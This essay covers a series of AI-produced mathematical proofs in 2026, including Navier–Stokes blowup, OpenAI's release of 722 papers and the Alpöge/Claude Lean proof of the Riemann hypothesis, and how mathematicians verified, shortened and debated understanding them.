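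Specialists began to rewrite the paper that same month. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) presented a "readable and accessible" version of the collapsing vortex. It explained how the pieces determine one another and introduced a new linear model that makes the inner core easier to understand. In November, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) did the same for the pulses and compared them with earlier constructions by human mathematicians, including the intermittent waves that Tristan Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol had used for another problem about the same equations.

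Such rewriting is better evidence of understanding than a specialist's claim to have understood. On Avigad's account, people understand a proof if they can do things with it, and these mathematicians could replace part of the model's explanation with one of their own. The rewriting took them between a few weeks and two months. In October, Zheng (2026) did the same for an AI construction for the Euler equations without an outside force. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* explains how the construction adds layers of oscillation to a smooth flow, each with a correction that keeps the flow an exact solution. Zheng also pointed out that the proof gives only an upper limit for the time at which the flow breaks down, and does not find where this happens or show that a slightly different flow would break down too.

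A report of how the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof would be much harder to digest. According to NPR, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or very roughly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to read it all. Yet people did follow some of it while the agents were working. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI compared the researchers to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating" different groups of agents, and Metz reports that the researchers passed key ideas from one group to another.

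The paper's flaws also had human causes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the same problem with AI, and OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours that somebody had solved it. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's announcement forced him and Alpöge to publish before they were ready. He considers OpenAI's paper terribly written and is also unhappy with his and Alpöge's, though he says the introduction to theirs at least has all the key ideas. OpenAI has since responded to the mismatch between its paper and the Lean code by saying that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

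### 722 papers at once

By the time OpenAI released its collection of papers on 6 October, there were far too few people to digest all the material. Sources disagree about the size of the release, apparently because some count papers and others count results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 722 papers on 372 problems, Superinteressante gives 377 results, and Understanding AI gives 706.

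Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than 90% of them.

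Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Most of the October results prove or disprove a general statement by a general argument. This weakens the reassurance Gowers found in May, when he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. But a general proof may still combine known ideas and need only a short series of hints.

Most of the papers also lack the record that made the unit distance proof easier to follow. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. Readers of the other papers have to work out for themselves which steps are important and what else the model tried.

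The most striking paper in the release was about the Riemann zeta function. The zeros that matter for the distribution of prime numbers have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts are all 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The result implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, while the Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about 10⁸.

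Leech and colleagues give the length of this paper as 199 pages and Superinteressante gives it as 49, possibly because OpenAI released two papers on the subject. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. Someone who can do that has clearly found the plan behind the proof, but half a page may not be enough for anyone else, because an expert's summary leaves out what experts already know.

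In November, another mathematician published *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), which proves a result of this kind using the Gaussian integers. The author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it. So within about six weeks, people could both summarise a machine's result and reach a similar one by another route.

Something similar happened to the partial result Claude found in August while attempting the full hypothesis. Earlier work had shown that slightly more than 5/12 of the zeros have real part 1/2, and Claude raised this to slightly more than 2/3. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the work to understand how it related to earlier research, while Claude and another employee formalised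 it in Lean.

By November, Ye had found a new proof, presented in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026), that builds on two older papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and one by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined the papers' methods 26 years before Claude. This is hard to judge because Ye already knew that the result was true and roughly what a proof needed. But the new proof shows that people can explain the result in terms that number theorists already had.

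Nobody outside a small group can yet judge one of OpenAI's longest proofs. On 26 October, the company said that its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is part of another Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof. According to the latest report, from early November, the committee was still holding it back and said that it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. OpenAI did release two other results on 26 October, on the Kakeya conjecture and on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems, so that experts could start working out what they meant.

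### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version covering a family of similar functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. Many reports repeated his remark that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. According to Techno-Science (2026), he apologised three days later and said he had been joking. The figure is therefore not evidence that the proof is too long to write out for people.

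The proof passed every test. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check that Rubinstein ran with an AI assistant at the University of Waterloo and finished on 21 November. All the files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every file a second time. A separately written checker then found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and several others ran their own checks. Maynard put his confidence in the result at 98 or 99%.

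Alpöge described the main idea in his announcement, which thezvi quotes. It comes from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns the number of solutions to an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, as (x − 1)² is zero twice at x = 1. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

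Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but differentiation has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had a toy example that suggested a substitute, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the full problem. The substitute was a chain of theta lifts, which are an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or about 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians, but added that in retrospect it could hardly have been anything else.

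He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. According to Hindustan Times, he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He later called the code "full of garbage" and said he expected most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone found a simpler route.

Part of that prediction came true almost immediately, on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter Lean proofs of the same theorems. One, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other, meant to be compact, has about 76,000. Rubinstein checked the compact version in a day, and six different kernels accepted it. More than 99% of the original code was therefore unnecessary for proving the theorems. The readable version is about four times as long as the compact one,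 so the shortest proof is not necessarily the easiest to follow.

Other mathematicians started writing explanations for human readers. Rubinstein published a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright. The second version also works out the simplest case in full, which should help readers as the case p = 2 does with McKay's proof.

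On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note written with the help of ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its central result, the fourth-power criterion. To apply it, one evaluates a weighted sum over certain primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, then adds the values together after multiplying the one at j⁴ by 4j³. These multipliers compensate for the widening gaps between fourth powers, since j⁴ grows at the rate 4j³. If the total never rises much above a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

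An upper limit on the total is enough to rule out a zero with a real part other than 1/2, because such a zero would make the total swing up and down more and more widely until an upward swing eventually exceeded the limit. Holtz proves this implication but doesn't prove that the total stays below the limit. Proving that is the hardest part of the number theory, and readers still have to turn to the Lean proof for it.

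| Date | Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| 25 November | Sernau's readable Lean proof | 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| 25 November | Sernau's compact Lean proof | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| 2 December | Holtz's note | 6 pages | The bound on the weighted sum |

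The only complete versions of the Riemann hypothesis proof are computer code, since both versions in ordinary mathematical language are unfinished. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete account for human readers as of December. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize for the problem. The institute's rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a Lean certificate is not enough by itself.

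### How mathematicians reacted

Mathematicians disagreed less about whether the Riemann proof was correct than about whether it should have been released in that form. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville told Nature the release was "garbled" and that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. In the same collection of reactions, Radziwiłł says that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which this proof does not answer.

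Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. He borrowed Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In his view, Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. He thinks having a proof has become clearly different from understanding it.

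Conrad and Calegari agree that the explanation is missing, but disagree about whose job it is to provide it. An author normally knows things about a proof that nobody else does, which supports Conrad's view. Tao noted that the Riemann proof at least has a human author whom people can consult. But that author cannot yet answer questions about the parts that Claude contributed, which are the parts others most need to ask about. In support of Calegari's view, other people started explaining the proof within a day of seeing it, which they could not have done if Alpöge had waited to share it until he understood it all.

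Maynard fully accepted the theorem and was very excited that someone had solved the problem, but he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so the certificate mostly confirmed what number theorists already believed. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said. He also thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it.

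Tao was harsher at first. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the landscape barren. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writing on the day of the announcement, expected the proof to stand and thought people would need years to distil its ideas. It is too early to say who is right about the pace. Sernau's versions and Holtz's note have appeared since Aaronson wrote, but neither has made the central inequality easy to understand.

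Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the same day and is a useful comparison. Conrad had been reading it for months when another Stanford mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Like Mochizuki's readers, Conrad had no certificate he could use to judge whether the proof was worth reading.

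### Strange ideas or bad writing

A machine's proof can be hard to read because it is badly written or because its ideas are unfamiliar. If it is badly written, people who know the field should be able to repair it with concepts they already have, and it should become much shorter as they do. If its ideas are unfamiliar, the same people should get stuck at particular steps and make progress only after inventing or learning a new concept.

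Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the AI proofs were hard to follow because they were badly written. Sawin simplified the unit distance proof by using one prime instead of many, and Radziwiłł reduced a paper of at least 49 pages to half a page. Ye reached the August result through two older papers. In the Navier–Stokes proof, specialists recognised waves similar to those that Buckmaster and Vicol had already used. Even the most surprising step that Alpöge describes concerns the length of a chain of theta lifts, which humans invented.

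These examples are not representative of all the proofs, because people publish short versions only of the proofs they have managed to shorten. A proof can also be hard to understand because it uses so many ideas, even if each of them is familiar. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Very few people know all of it, so mathematicians may come to understand the proof only as a community, as they do the classification of finite simple groups.

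Training could account for much of the bad writing, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with school word problems. Training that rewards accepted proofs gives a system no reason to remove useless lemmas. Sernau's versions suggest that this clutter can be removed later, since Claude could help cut it when asked for a shorter proof. Lean could check after every change that the argument still held.

So far, step 6 has only limited support. The systems of 2026 often produced proofs without explaining them well, but that doesn't show they couldn't. Claude wrote up its own result in August, and AI models helped with almost every later attempt to make the Riemann proof shorter or more readable. People still chose what to explain and decided when an explanation was good enough. Nobody has published a test of whether readers of Rubinstein's guide or Holtz's note can reconstruct the argument or use it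 on another problem.

The main inequality in the Riemann proof is the most likely place to find an idea that people cannot easily translate. Rubinstein has broken it into thirteen hypotheses, and Holtz has left it out. If number theorists can prove those hypotheses by methods they know, the inequality was hard to understand mostly because of how it was written. If they first have to learn a new concept from the Lean code, Claude will have added that concept to mathematics, and somebody will have to work out how to teach it.
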